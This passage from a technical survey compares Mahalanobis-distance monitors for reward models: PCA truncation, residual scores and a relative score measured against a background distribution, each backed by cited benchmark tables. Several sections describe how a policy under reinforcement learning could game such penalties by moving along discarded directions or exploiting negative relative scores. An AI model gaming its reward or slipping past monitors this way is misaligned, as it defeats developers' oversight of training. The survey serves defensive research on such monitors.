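Random-matrix theory gives a cut-off that depends on n and d. If the noise has variance 1, then at d = 4,096 and n = 1,000 noise alone produces sample eigenvalues up to (1 + √4.096)² ≈ 9.14, and anything clearly above that reflects real structure. Developers who want to reconstruct the data, not just detect structure, need a higher cut-off. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) gives the threshold that minimizes reconstruction error. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) sets out the formula for non-square data,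 which here gives a threshold at a sample eigenvalue of about 12.6. That corresponds to a true variance of about 7.9, so the rule drops some directions that are detectable but too poorly estimated to help reconstruction.

Both cut-offs need the noise variance. The 2013 paper estimates it from the median singular value of the data matrix (singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a factor of √n). This estimate assumes white noise. An embedding whose eigenvalues decline gradually also has no clear boundary between noise and signal. *ScreeNOT* (2020) computes a threshold for correlated noise of unknown structure, given only a loose upper bound on the number of signal directions. It is meant to replace plotting the eigenvalues and looking for an elbow.

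We can also choose k by the negative log-likelihood of held-out examples under a Gaussian model, the same criterion that the last section used to choose α. Russo, Li and Villez (2019) use it in *Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score*. They explain that the error in reconstructing held-out examples cannot be used to choose k, because each example is used to compute its own projection and the error therefore always falls as k grows. The Gaussian model needs a variance for the discarded directions, which a later part of this section supplies. Their simulations had 1,024 examples and at most 50 variables, conditions far from those of a reward model with few pairs.

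If developers have examples of exploitative responses, they can choose the k that detects them best, but that choice may not transfer to other exploits. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried several values of k on features from image classifiers. Among 128, 256, 512 and 768, AUROC was highest at 768 for natural images and at 256 for medical ones. The average across all benchmarks stayed between 93.0% and 93.5%, so the choice mattered little overall. However, their detector also scores the part of the features that projection discards, which probably reduces the effect of a poor choice of k.

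### ReMaD's rule and its experiments

*ReMaD* applies the projected score to image-embedding models that have not been fine-tuned on the target dataset. It centres each embedding on the mean of its image class, computes one covariance shared by all classes, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. By default it keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. If the eigenvalue at the 95% point is still more than 1% of the largest, it keeps only 95%, because a slowly declining tail would otherwise bring in many noisy directions.

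The rule needs no validation data, but it has the same weaknesses as any share-of-variance rule. When one direction holds more than 95% of the variance, the eigenvalue at the 95% point is the largest eigenvalue, so the test always results in the early cut, which keeps a single direction.

The experiments used three pretrained models (OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2), with embeddings of 512 to 768 entries, and four image datasets, including MIDOG, which consists of breast-cancer cell images. Each dataset had "near" outliers, which resembled the ordinary images, and "far" outliers, which did not. The table shows the reported AUROC, in percent, averaged over the three models.

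| Dataset | Outliers | Euclidean distance | Full Mahalanobis | ReMaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | near | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-1k | far | 64.4 | 81.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 80.6 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 89.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 73.2 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 76.5 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| MIDOG | near | 70.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| MIDOG | far | 77.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

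ReMaD had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Most of the gain is on ImageNet, where it ranges from 1.7 to 7.8 points per comparison. On the other datasets it is never more than about one point.

These results do not show that truncation makes up for a shortage of data. The gain is largest on ImageNet, where the full covariance has almost no sampling error because it is estimated from more than a million training images in at most 768 dimensions. The second argument for projecting is a more likely explanation: the low-variance directions added variation to ordinary scores without helping to detect these outliers. The paper leaves settings with few examples to future work.

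### Errors in the kept directions

With few examples, the kept directions are wrong too. The standard way to study this is the spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have large variances and all the others have variance 1. Take one such direction, with variance L, and let c = d/n. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the squared overlap between the true direction v and the estimated direction u, both of length one, when n and d are large:

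$$(u^\top v)^2 = \frac{(L-1)^2 - c}{(L-1)(L-1+c)} \quad\text{if } L > 1+\sqrt{c}, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An overlap of 1 means the estimate is exact. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) gives the same formula for d ≤ n, but Nadler's derivation does not require that restriction.

At d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, c is 4.096 and the threshold is 1 + √4.096 ≈ 3.02. If L is below the threshold, the leading sample direction is asymptotically perpendicular to the true one, so, as Johnstone puts it, nothing can be estimated. For L = 10, the squared overlap is (81 − 4.096)/(9 × 13.096) ≈ 0.65, so the estimated direction is about 36 degrees from the true one.

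A finite sample has no sharp threshold, but Nadler shows that the estimate can still fail abruptly. When the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the signal eigenvalue, the leading sample direction jumps from near the true direction to a random one.

The sample eigenvalue is also too large, by the formula from the second section. The table combines the two errors. Its last column gives the average amount that the estimated direction adds to the score of an ordinary held-out response. This average should be 1.

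| True variance L | Sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 34.2 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 104.1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Projection makes the scores of ordinary responses too low, whereas the full inverse makes them too high when d is below n. The scores are too low because PCA picks the directions in which this particular sample happened to vary most. With 20 kept directions whose true variances are all close to 10, ordinary responses score about 9.4 on average instead of 20. A chi-squared cut-off of 37.6, meant to flag 1% of them, would flag practically none, and the cut-off would have to be about 17.7 to flag 1%.

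Recalibrating the threshold reverses most of this damage when L is large. A response that moves along the true direction moves less along the estimated one, but ordinary responses vary less along that direction too. Relative to ordinary variation, the squared shift keeps about 95% of its size at L = 10 and 74% at L = 5.

Correcting the eigenvalues leaves the tilted directions as they are. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* makes this point about all eigenvalue corrections, including the shrinkage methods of the last section, and adds that prior information about the directions can reduce their error. For a reward model, the obvious remedy is more responses. With 2,000 independent responses, the squared overlap at L = 10 rises to 0.79, and with 100,000 it rises to 0.995. The 2,000 responses in 1,000 preference pairs are equivalent to between 1,000 and 2,000 independent ones, depending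 on how much of the variance along a direction lies between prompts.

### Scoring the discarded part

The main drawback of projection is that a response deviating only in discarded directions scores zero. In the two-dimensional example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, keeping only the first direction leaves the score of (1, 1) at 0.5 but lowers that of (1, −1) from 50 to 0, so the more unusual response gets the lower score. This matters if outliers differ in low-variance directions, as *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found for image classifiers. A policy in training could also learn to move along the discarded directions without penalty.

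The usual repair is a second score for the residual r, the part of the deviation that lies outside the kept directions. Probabilistic PCA, the Gaussian model that Russo and colleagues use, keeps k eigenvalues and gives all the other directions one shared variance, the average of the discarded eigenvalues:

$$s(z) = s_k(z) + \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\hat\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S) - \sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j}{d-k}.$$

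The shared variance adds one parameter. At d = 4,096 and k = 100, it brings the total from 404,650 for the kept directions and eigenvalues to 404,651, compared with 8,390,656 for a full covariance. The squared length of r is the squared length of the whole deviation minus the squared deviations along the kept directions, so calculating it requires no further directions.

The shared variance is easy to estimate because the estimate averages over thousands of directions. With 20 directions of variance near 10, 4,076 of variance 1, and 1,000 responses, the estimate is about 0.98, although the individual noise eigenvalues are either zero or between 1.05 and 9.14. Ordinary responses have an average residual score of about 4,230, only 4% above the nominal 4,076. But a chi-squared cut-off meant to flag 1% of them would flag more than a quarter, so the threshold has to come from held-out scores.

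Adding the two parts can hide a shift in the kept directions. In this example, the residual score of ordinary responses has a standard deviation of more than 90, so a shift of 30 in the 20 kept directions, though large for those directions, is hard to detect in the sum. Engineers who monitor industrial processes chart the two parts separately for this reason, and developers can likewise give each its own threshold. Even with its own threshold, the residual needs a squared shift of roughly 210 noise variances to catch half of the shifted responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the kept directions need about 18.

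Krumpl and colleagues multiply the two scores, so they don't need to choose a weight. They tested each score alone and their product on features from several layers of an image classifier, keeping 512 directions. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Benchmark | Kept directions only | Residual only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images (ImageNet-1k) | 89.9 | 76.4 | 89.9 |
| Medical images | 91.4 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
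| Industrial images | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Average | 92.2 | 88.6 | 93.5 |

On the medical images, the discarded directions alone detected outliers better than the kept ones. The product of the two scores was never much worse than the better one, which is useful when developers do not know in advance where the outliers will appear.

The shared variance assumes that the discarded directions all have the same variance. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found otherwise in image embeddings. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct ordinary embeddings, then scored the reconstruction error by its squared length and by its Mahalanobis score. Averaged over five tests on medical images, the AUROC was 81.6% for the squared length and 86.0% for the Mahalanobis score. Most of that gain made up for the low AUROC of the network's squared length, since the squared length of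 a PCA residual reached 85.0%.

Their score also needs a full covariance for the residuals, which at width 4,096 means estimating the 8.4 million entries that projection was meant to avoid. On their smallest reference set, which had 1,535 images in 384 dimensions (0.25 dimensions per image), every method they compared scored below 60%. With a thousand preference pairs, one variance shared by all the discarded directions seems safer. Developers with more data could group the discarded directions by eigenvalue, using one part of the reference set to form a few groups and the other to estimate a variance for each.

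### A fixed projection or a learned one

PCA and InfoRM's learned bottleneck both produce a short vector, but PCA keeps the directions that vary most without using the judges' choices, while the bottleneck is trained to keep features that predict preferences. In pooled responses, what varies most may be the topic of the prompt, and a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem may differ only in a direction that PCA discards. The bottleneck should retain such a direction if its relevance can be learned from the pairs.

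InfoRM's encoder has to learn from the judges' labels, one per pair, whereas PCA learns from all 4,096 numbers in every embedding and can use any number of unjudged responses. PCA's errors are also easier to predict, because the overlap formula roughly predicts which directions a given sample can recover, and no comparable formula exists for a trained encoder. A projection fixed without any data has no estimation error. González and colleagues used one that averaged neighbouring values in a scan's feature map until fewer than 10,000 remained, but the entries of a language-model embedding have no spatial order that would make neighbours worth averaging.

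Developers can bring PCA closer to the preference task without fitting an encoder. They can apply it to the differences δ between the paired embeddings, so that the topic of the prompt cancels and the leading directions are those in which answers to the same prompt differ most. This still ignores the labels, and 1,000 pairs give only 1,000 differences, so the errors in the table apply in full. The deviation must also be measured from a within-prompt centre, as in the first section. Developers can also add the reward weights θ to the kept directions, so that the score covers the one direction along which the reward changes. With few pairs, θ is poorly estimated, but training will push the policy along it whether or not it matches what the judges wanted.

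## Position four: subtract a background distance

PCA projection drops the directions along which the reference set varies little. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) instead subtract a second score, measured against a broader background distribution. They argue that the Mahalanobis score misses outliers that resemble ordinary examples because the two look alike in most directions, and the variation along those directions hides the few in which they differ. The subtraction is meant to cancel the shared directions, and it doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep.

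### The relative score as a likelihood ratio

Their setting is classification. As in ReMaD, each class k has its own mean μₖ and all classes share one within-class covariance Σ. The background is a single Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, fitted to the same training examples without their labels. The relative Mahalanobis score for class k is

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

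and the outlier score is the smallest value over the classes.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the Mahalanobis score, minus half the log-determinant of the covariance, minus a constant. Subtracting one log-density from the other gives

$$\log\frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) + \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by relative score is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio. But the term shifts the score at which the two densities are equal away from zero, so zero is a poor threshold. Suppose that a foreground and a background in 128 dimensions have the same mean, and the background variance is 1.5 times the foreground variance in every direction. Foreground examples then have an average relative score of 128 − 128/1.5 ≈ 43, and the two densities are equal at a score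 of 52.

The background covariance equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means, and K class means vary along at most K − 1 directions. Subtracting the background distance therefore leaves a score that depends on the embedding only through at most K − 1 linear combinations of its entries, however many entries it has. With 100 classes, that is at most 99 numbers. The relative score therefore also projects the embedding, but it selects directions by how well they separate the classes.

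### The eigen-analysis and the simulation

To test the idea, Ren and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and treated images from CIFAR-10, a collection with 10 categories, as outliers. Along each principal direction of Σ, they compared the two sets' average squared deviation divided by that direction's eigenvalue. The outliers scored clearly higher than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions of largest variance and about the same along the rest. The remaining directions made up a large part of the total score, which had an AUROC of 74.98%. Subtracting the background distance reduced their contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC to 81.08%. The researchers conjecture that the top directions encode differences between categories and the others encode features common to all the images.

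They also built a case where this explanation is true by construction. Two classes in 1,024 dimensions have means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every coordinate. The outliers have means of −3 and +3 in the first coordinate and match the classes in every other coordinate. An outlier is about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its score. But ordinary scores average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so that shift is hard to see. A Gaussian approximation gives an AUROC of about 83%, and they measured 83.13%.

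The background variance in the first coordinate is 1² + 0.25² = 1.0625, so an outlier's background score there is only about 8.5. Its relative score is about 56, while ordinary examples average about zero. The measured AUROC was 100%. The example favours subtraction because the outliers differ along the same direction as the classes. The relative score would not have detected outliers that differed only in the second coordinate, however far out they were.

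### Results before and after fine-tuning

In the same 2021 experiments, the gain depended heavily on whether the network had been fine-tuned on the ordinary examples. The table gives AUROC in percent, before and after this fine-tuning, for networks pretrained on large general datasets. ViT is an image model, and BERT is a language model that the team trained on DNA sequences for the genomics task.

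| Task | Model | Mahalanobis, before | Relative, before | Mahalanobis, after | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, outliers from CIFAR-10 | ViT | 67.19 | 79.91 | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| CIFAR-10, outliers from CIFAR-100 | ViT | 84.88 | 89.73 | 99.87 | 98.82 |
| CLINC user intents | BERT | 75.48 | 91.98 | 97.92 | 97.62 |
| Bacterial genomics | BERT | 48.46 | 60.36 | 55.87 | 72.04 |

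Before fine-tuning, subtracting the background distance gained 5 to 17 points. After fine-tuning, the plain score was slightly better on three of the four tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel.

The exception is genomics, where the plain score got worse as training went on. With a network trained from scratch, its AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000, when the network classified 99.96% of its training examples correctly. The relative score improved along with test accuracy and then levelled off. A reward model trained for many passes over a few pairs may overfit in a similar way, although the genomics result alone cannot show that the relative score would help.

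Later tests support the same pattern. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared many pretrained image models and found that subtraction helped most in models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, the source of the ordinary images. For 12 models that had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 37.2% for both the plain and relative scores. Scaling every embedding to length one first helped these models more than subtraction did, lowering the average rate to 36.0% for the plain score and 36.1% for the relative score.

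*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows that the relative score is formally related to a Bayesian mixture model that allows for unseen classes. It generalises the score with hierarchical priors, which let classes share information about their covariances. The resulting models improved on existing methods mainly when classes had different covariances and few examples each.

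A penalty in reinforcement learning also has to withstand a policy trained to lower it. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, ran a similar test by altering the pixels of 128 CIFAR-10 images to make a fine-tuned ViT score them as ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33% for the plain score and from 97.11% to 71.84% for the relative score. The relative score held up better, but it still lost 25 points to a change that is hard to see. Reinforcement learning puts no such limit on how far a response may change.

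### Tests on language-model outputs

The experiment closest to a reward model's task is from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and trained a translation model on English–French sentence pairs. They embedded each output by averaging the model's final-layer vectors over the output's tokens.

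Text generation has no classes, so they fitted the foreground Gaussian to the reference outputs in the training data. They fitted the background Gaussian to outputs the model produced from general web text. The background outputs need no labels, and they include the mistakes the model makes on unfamiliar inputs. They used 10,000 examples for each Gaussian in summarisation and 100,000 in translation. The table gives AUROC in percent for scores computed on the outputs.

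| Task | Source of the outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail news | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Summarisation | 38 other news publishers | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Summarisation | Informal Reddit stories | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Translation | News from 2014 | 60.9 | 78.6 |
| Translation | Noisy Reddit comments | 79.4 | 92.2 |
| Translation | Legal text | 48.2 | 35.5 |

Subtraction raised the AUROC by one to three points in summarisation, where the plain score was already good, and by 13 to 18 points on the first two translation sets. On legal text, it moved the AUROC further below chance, meaning that legal translations tended to look more ordinary under the relative score than held-out examples from the training domain. The legal set had the best translations of any test set and the highest single-word overlap with the training data, so it may have been a mistake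 to label it an outlier.

In the same study, human raters judged the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Across all four, the rank correlation between the relative output score (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) and quality was 0.385, practically the same as the plain score's 0.384. Among the BBC summaries alone, which come from the training domain, it was 0.053. The score separates domains that differ in quality, but within the training domain it is almost unrelated to quality. This weakness matters for a monitor because reward hacking often consists of responses to familiar prompts that are worse than their rewards indicate.

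Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate foreground from background embeddings. It detected the CNN and Daily Mail summaries better, at 98.9%, but was worse at distinguishing slightly unfamiliar text from very unfamiliar text. The paper shows that the relative score reduces to a linear classifier of this kind when the two covariances are equal.

More recent uses include *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which measures how realistic artificial bad weather looks in photographs. The foreground is real images of the target condition, and the background is all real images taken in bad weather.

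### Choosing a foreground and a background for a reward model

Preference data has prompts, pairs and labels but no classes, so the simplest choice is a single Gaussian for all responses. Ren and colleagues found that such a score had an AUROC of only 52.88% with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. *Rainproof* (2022), a study of unfamiliar inputs in text generation, also objects to the single Gaussian, because its plots of a translation model's embeddings show several separate clusters, and the overall mean need not lie near any of them. Subtracting a background distance does not fix this, because the foreground Gaussian still has only one centre.

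There are at least three candidate pairs for a reward model, and none of the studies above applied any of them to one.

One option uses chosen responses as the foreground and all responses as the background. If the foreground covariance is computed separately within the chosen and rejected groups and then averaged, the two groups act as two classes. By the K − 1 rule, the relative score then depends only on the linear combination of the embedding that best separates chosen from rejected responses. That makes it a second linear reward fitted to the same preferences, and it would miss a strange response that looked ordinary along that direction. Fitting the foreground covariance to the chosen responses alone avoids the reduction to one direction, but some directions can then contribute negatively to the score. Suppose the chosen responses have variance 1.5 along some direction and the rejected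 ones 0.5, with equal means. The pooled variance is 1, and a response at distance x from the mean contributes x²/1.5 − x², which is negative for every x except 0.

The second pair uses the within-prompt covariance as the foreground and the total covariance as the background, with each prompt as a class. This is the direct counterpart of the 2021 method. Measure both scores from the prompt's own centre m(x), and take a direction with within-prompt variance w and between-prompt share ρ. The total variance is w/(1 − ρ), so the direction's contribution is

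$$\frac{(z-m)^2}{w} - \frac{(z-m)^2(1-\rho)}{w} = \rho\,\frac{(z-m)^2}{w}.$$

Subtraction multiplies each term of the within-prompt score by ρ, the between-prompt share of the variance in that direction. For example, a move of one unit contributes 9 along a direction with within-prompt variance 0.1 and between-prompt variance 0.9, but only 0.11 if the within-prompt variance is 0.9 and the between-prompt variance is 0.1. This weighting makes sense in an image classifier, where differences between classes are the signal. In a reward model, directions with high ρ probably encode the topic, while length, tone and format may vary mostly between answers to the same prompt. The score would then give full weight to a response that goes off topic and little weight to one that is padded or repetitive.

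The third pair, which is closest to the 2022 experiments, uses SFT responses as the foreground and general text as the background. Those experiments used reference outputs as the foreground and model text as the background, so the score could also pick up differences between human and machine writing. Developers could avoid this by sampling both sets from the SFT model, with the task's prompts for the foreground and a broad mix of prompts for the background. This pair needs no judgements and can use large samples. The score is higher for responses that resemble general text more than they resemble SFT responses. An exploit that resembles neither, such as one word repeated for a page, is far from both distributions, so much of its distance can cancel in the subtraction.

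### Estimation error with few examples

Whether subtraction removes estimation error depends on where the two covariances come from. In the earlier example with 128 dimensions and 300 reference responses, ordinary held-out responses had a mean score of 226 and a standard deviation of about 38. If the foreground and background distributions were identical, the ideal relative score would be zero for every response.

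If the 300 responses form two groups of 150, and developers compute the within-group and total covariances from the same 300, the errors in the two matrices are almost the same. They cancel except in the direction between the group means, and the relative score to either group varies across ordinary responses with a standard deviation of less than 4. If developers fit the background to a separate set of 300 responses, the two errors are independent. The average relative score is still near zero, but its standard deviation is about 35, nearly as large as before subtraction.

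The average score also shifts when the background set differs in size from the foreground set. With 300 foreground responses and a very large background set, ordinary responses score about 226 − 128 = 98. With the sizes reversed, they score about −98, and a monitor that treated negative scores as familiar would pass nearly everything. A threshold from one fit therefore cannot be reused for another. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* leaves its scores unscaled for a related reason, which is that their size depends on the embedding dimension and the fitted covariances.

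With 1,000 preference pairs and a width of 4,096, the pseudoinverse is even more harmful here than in the plain score. The pooled matrix covers more directions than the difference matrix, so some directions have variance in the background but none in the foreground. Moving along these directions raises only the background score, which lowers the relative score without limit.

Adding the same ridge term κ to both covariances prevents this, but it brings back the loophole that shrinkage had closed. A direction outside the span of the reference set gets a weight of 1/κ in both scores, so it contributes exactly zero to the relative score. More than half of the directions would drop out this way. The cancellation removes noise, but it also removes the only signal that a response is unlike anything in the reference set.

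### How a penalty can turn into a bonus

A monitor that flags high scores still works when some scores are negative, but negative scores are a problem for a reinforcement learning penalty because training pushes the policy toward whatever lowers it. The penalty formula also takes a square root, which is undefined for negative scores, so developers would have to penalise the relative score itself or transform it first.

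When both covariances come from the same data by the class construction, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so it is at least as large in every direction. Its inverse is therefore no larger, and the quadratic part of the relative score, which dominates far from the means, is never negative. The score itself can still be negative near a class mean because its two terms are measured from different centres, but with K equally sized classes it cannot fall below −(K − 1).

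Different centres still matter for the within-prompt pair if developers measure the background score from the global mean. Suppose a direction has within-prompt variance 0.9 and between-prompt variance 0.1, and a prompt's centre is one between-prompt standard deviation from the global mean. The relative score is then lowest three within-prompt standard deviations from the prompt's centre, on the side away from the global mean. Moving there from the prompt's centre lowers the score by only 0.9, but the policy could make similar gains along many directions at once. Measuring both scores from the prompt's centre puts the minimum back at that centre.

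The score has no such floor when the two covariances are fitted to different data. Suppose that SFT responses and general text have the same mean along some direction, but SFT responses have variance 1 and general text has variance 0.5, perhaps because SFT responses vary widely in their use of headings and lists and web text rarely uses them. A response at distance x from the mean contributes x² − 2x² = −x², so a response ten units out has its score lowered by 100. The problem can also occur when the covariances are equal. If both variances are 1 and the background mean is 3 units above the foreground mean, a response at position z relative to the foreground mean scores z² − (z − 3)² = 6z − 9, which falls without limit as z decreases. An ordinary response at z = 0 scores −9 and an extreme one at z = −10 scores −69.

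Sampling error can cause the same reversal even when the true background is broader. Random-matrix theory gives the spread of ratios between two independent sample covariances. At 128 dimensions with 1,000 responses in each set, the true background variance must be about 2.9 times the foreground variance in every direction for the estimated difference to be positive in all of them. With 10,000 responses in each set, a factor of about 1.4 is enough. Choosing the shrinkage separately for each covariance adds error too. If a direction has almost no variance in either set, and shrinkage assigns it a variance of 0.2 in the foreground and 0.1 in the background, its weight in the relative score is 1/0.2 − 1/0.1 = −5.

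Clipping the score at zero removes the bonus but leaves a region in which the policy can move freely. A more complete repair uses the same centre for both scores and corrects the background covariance. Developers transform the embeddings so that the foreground covariance is the identity, find the principal directions of the background in those coordinates, and raise any background variance below 1 to 1. The relative score is then never negative and is lowest at the centre. However, directions in which the background was narrower than the foreground no longer affect the score, so a policy can still move along them without penalty. Keeping the plain Mahalanobis score as a second penalty, with its own strength, would cover those directions but would bring back the estimation errors that subtraction was meant to cancel.

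## Do low-variance directions carry signal or noise?

The four positions differ most in how they treat directions in which reference responses hardly vary. If a direction has variance 0.01 in an embedding whose average variance is 1, the plain Mahalanobis score multiplies a squared deviation along it by 100. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 cuts that weight to about 9, and PCA projection cuts it to zero. In a relative score, the weight is zero if the background variance is also 0.01, and 50 if the background variance is 0.02. The best treatment depends on whether unusual responses deviate along such directions more than ordinary ones do.

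### Evidence for signal

For each of the 15 categories of product or surface in their inspection dataset, Rippel and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the principal components with the most variance and another to those with the least, then used each to score photographs of intact and damaged items. The table gives AUROC in percent for the best single network stage, which has 272 features, and for the sum of the scores from all nine stages.

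| Components kept | Best stage | Sum of nine stages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Largest, holding 95% | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% | 89.6 | 94.0 |

The components with the last 1% of the variance detected defects about as well as the full set, and discarding them lowered performance by 3 to 5 points. At the best stage, the roughly 16 components with the last 0.01% of the variance still did better than the components holding 95%. Shrinkage may explain part of this, because removing the high-variance components greatly lowers the average variance, so the Ledoit–Wolf estimator used here discounts the remaining components less.

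Kamoi and Kobayashi reached a similar result in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. They define a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the usual terms over a chosen set of directions S:

$$\Delta_S^2 = \sum_{j\in S} \frac{\left(u_j^\top(z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The projected score in the PCA section is the case where S holds the first k directions. One experiment used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as outliers. Scoring with only the first 9 of its 512 directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 88.09%, below the 89.33% of Euclidean distance. Scoring with the other 503 gave 94.05%, against 93.92% for the full score. But those 503 directions were nearly useless for classification. A logistic regression on them identified the category of a CIFAR-10 image 20.5% of the time, compared with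 10% for guessing and 94.1% for a regression on the first 9 directions, which did as well as one on all 512.

The classification result is another reason to doubt InfoRM's bottleneck as a monitor, because the bottleneck may remove directions that are unrelated to the judges' choices but still separate strange text from ordinary text.

Di Salvo and colleagues compared how far outliers deviate in the low- and high-variance directions of their compression network's reconstruction errors. More than 90% of the variance of ordinary images' errors lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, they divided the outliers' average squared deviation by that of ordinary images not used to estimate the covariance. The average ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. However, detection was already easy in this case. The outliers came from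 a dataset of unrelated cell images, and even the plain squared length of the error had an AUROC of 99.87% on the group of tests that includes that dataset.

### Evidence for noise

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues tested the partial distance on outliers that are harder to detect, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. As they added directions in order of decreasing variance, AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% at 76 directions, then fell to about 75% with all of them. When they instead excluded the high-variance directions, AUROC fell. They chose 76 by looking at the outliers, so a developer without examples of outliers would probably do worse. The relative score slightly beat this peak without requiring a choice of how many directions to keep. *ReMaD* also found that dropping low-variance directions helped, mainly on ImageNet.

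The largest comparison gives a mixed answer. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the detection error of several pretrained image models using only the K highest-variance directions, then only the K lowest. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer, pretrained on a larger image collection, did best mainly with its low-variance directions. The team also found that a large average gap between outliers and ordinary images in many directions did not guarantee good detection.

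### Counting directions

The number of directions explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that the covariance is exact and the data are Gaussian. Each of the K directions in a score then adds 1 on average for ordinary responses, with variance 2. Let direction j add 1 + eⱼ on average for outliers, where eⱼ is its excess. In units of the ordinary scores' standard deviation, the gap between the two averages is

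$$G = \frac{\sum_j e_j}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

Adding a direction increases G only if its excess is more than about half the average excess of the directions already in the score. A direction can therefore contain signal and still make detection worse. This may be why AUROC peaked at 76 directions in Ren and colleagues' experiment, although their eigen-analysis showed a visible difference along the first 120.

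Kamoi and Kobayashi compared 9 high-variance directions with 503 low-variance ones. By the formula, the 503 would match the 9 even if their average excess were only 13% as large. The low-variance directions in their network do contain signal, since outliers spread more widely there than ordinary images, but their good performance as a group does not show that each one is more informative than a high-variance direction.

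Developers who knew the excess in every direction would get the largest G by multiplying each direction's term by its excess. The four scores can be read as guesses at those multipliers. The plain score assumes the same excess in every direction, and PCA projection assumes only the first k directions have any. Shrinkage multiplies the term for variance λ by λ/((1 − α)λ + αm), where m is the average variance, so it assumes more excess where the variance is high. The within-prompt relative score assumes the excess is proportional to the share of variance between prompts. None of these guesses uses examples of exploitative responses, so a guess that is right for one kind of outlier can be wrong for another.

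### What normalising the embeddings changes

Embeddings also differ in length, and Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that this is a main reason the score works for some image models and fails for others. Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly equal lengths, but in many of the 44 ImageNet models they tested, the lengths varied far more. Images with longer feature vectors got higher scores, whether or not they were outliers. To correct this, they divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance and before scoring.

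With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, normalising lowered the average share of outliers accepted across the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9% for the plain score and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative score. For SwinV2-B, the share fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. That model had also failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, such as noise, and failed none after normalisation. Three models did not improve. Two of them were vision transformers from the same training recipe, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as expected under a Gaussian. For one of these two, the share of outliers accepted with the plain score rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

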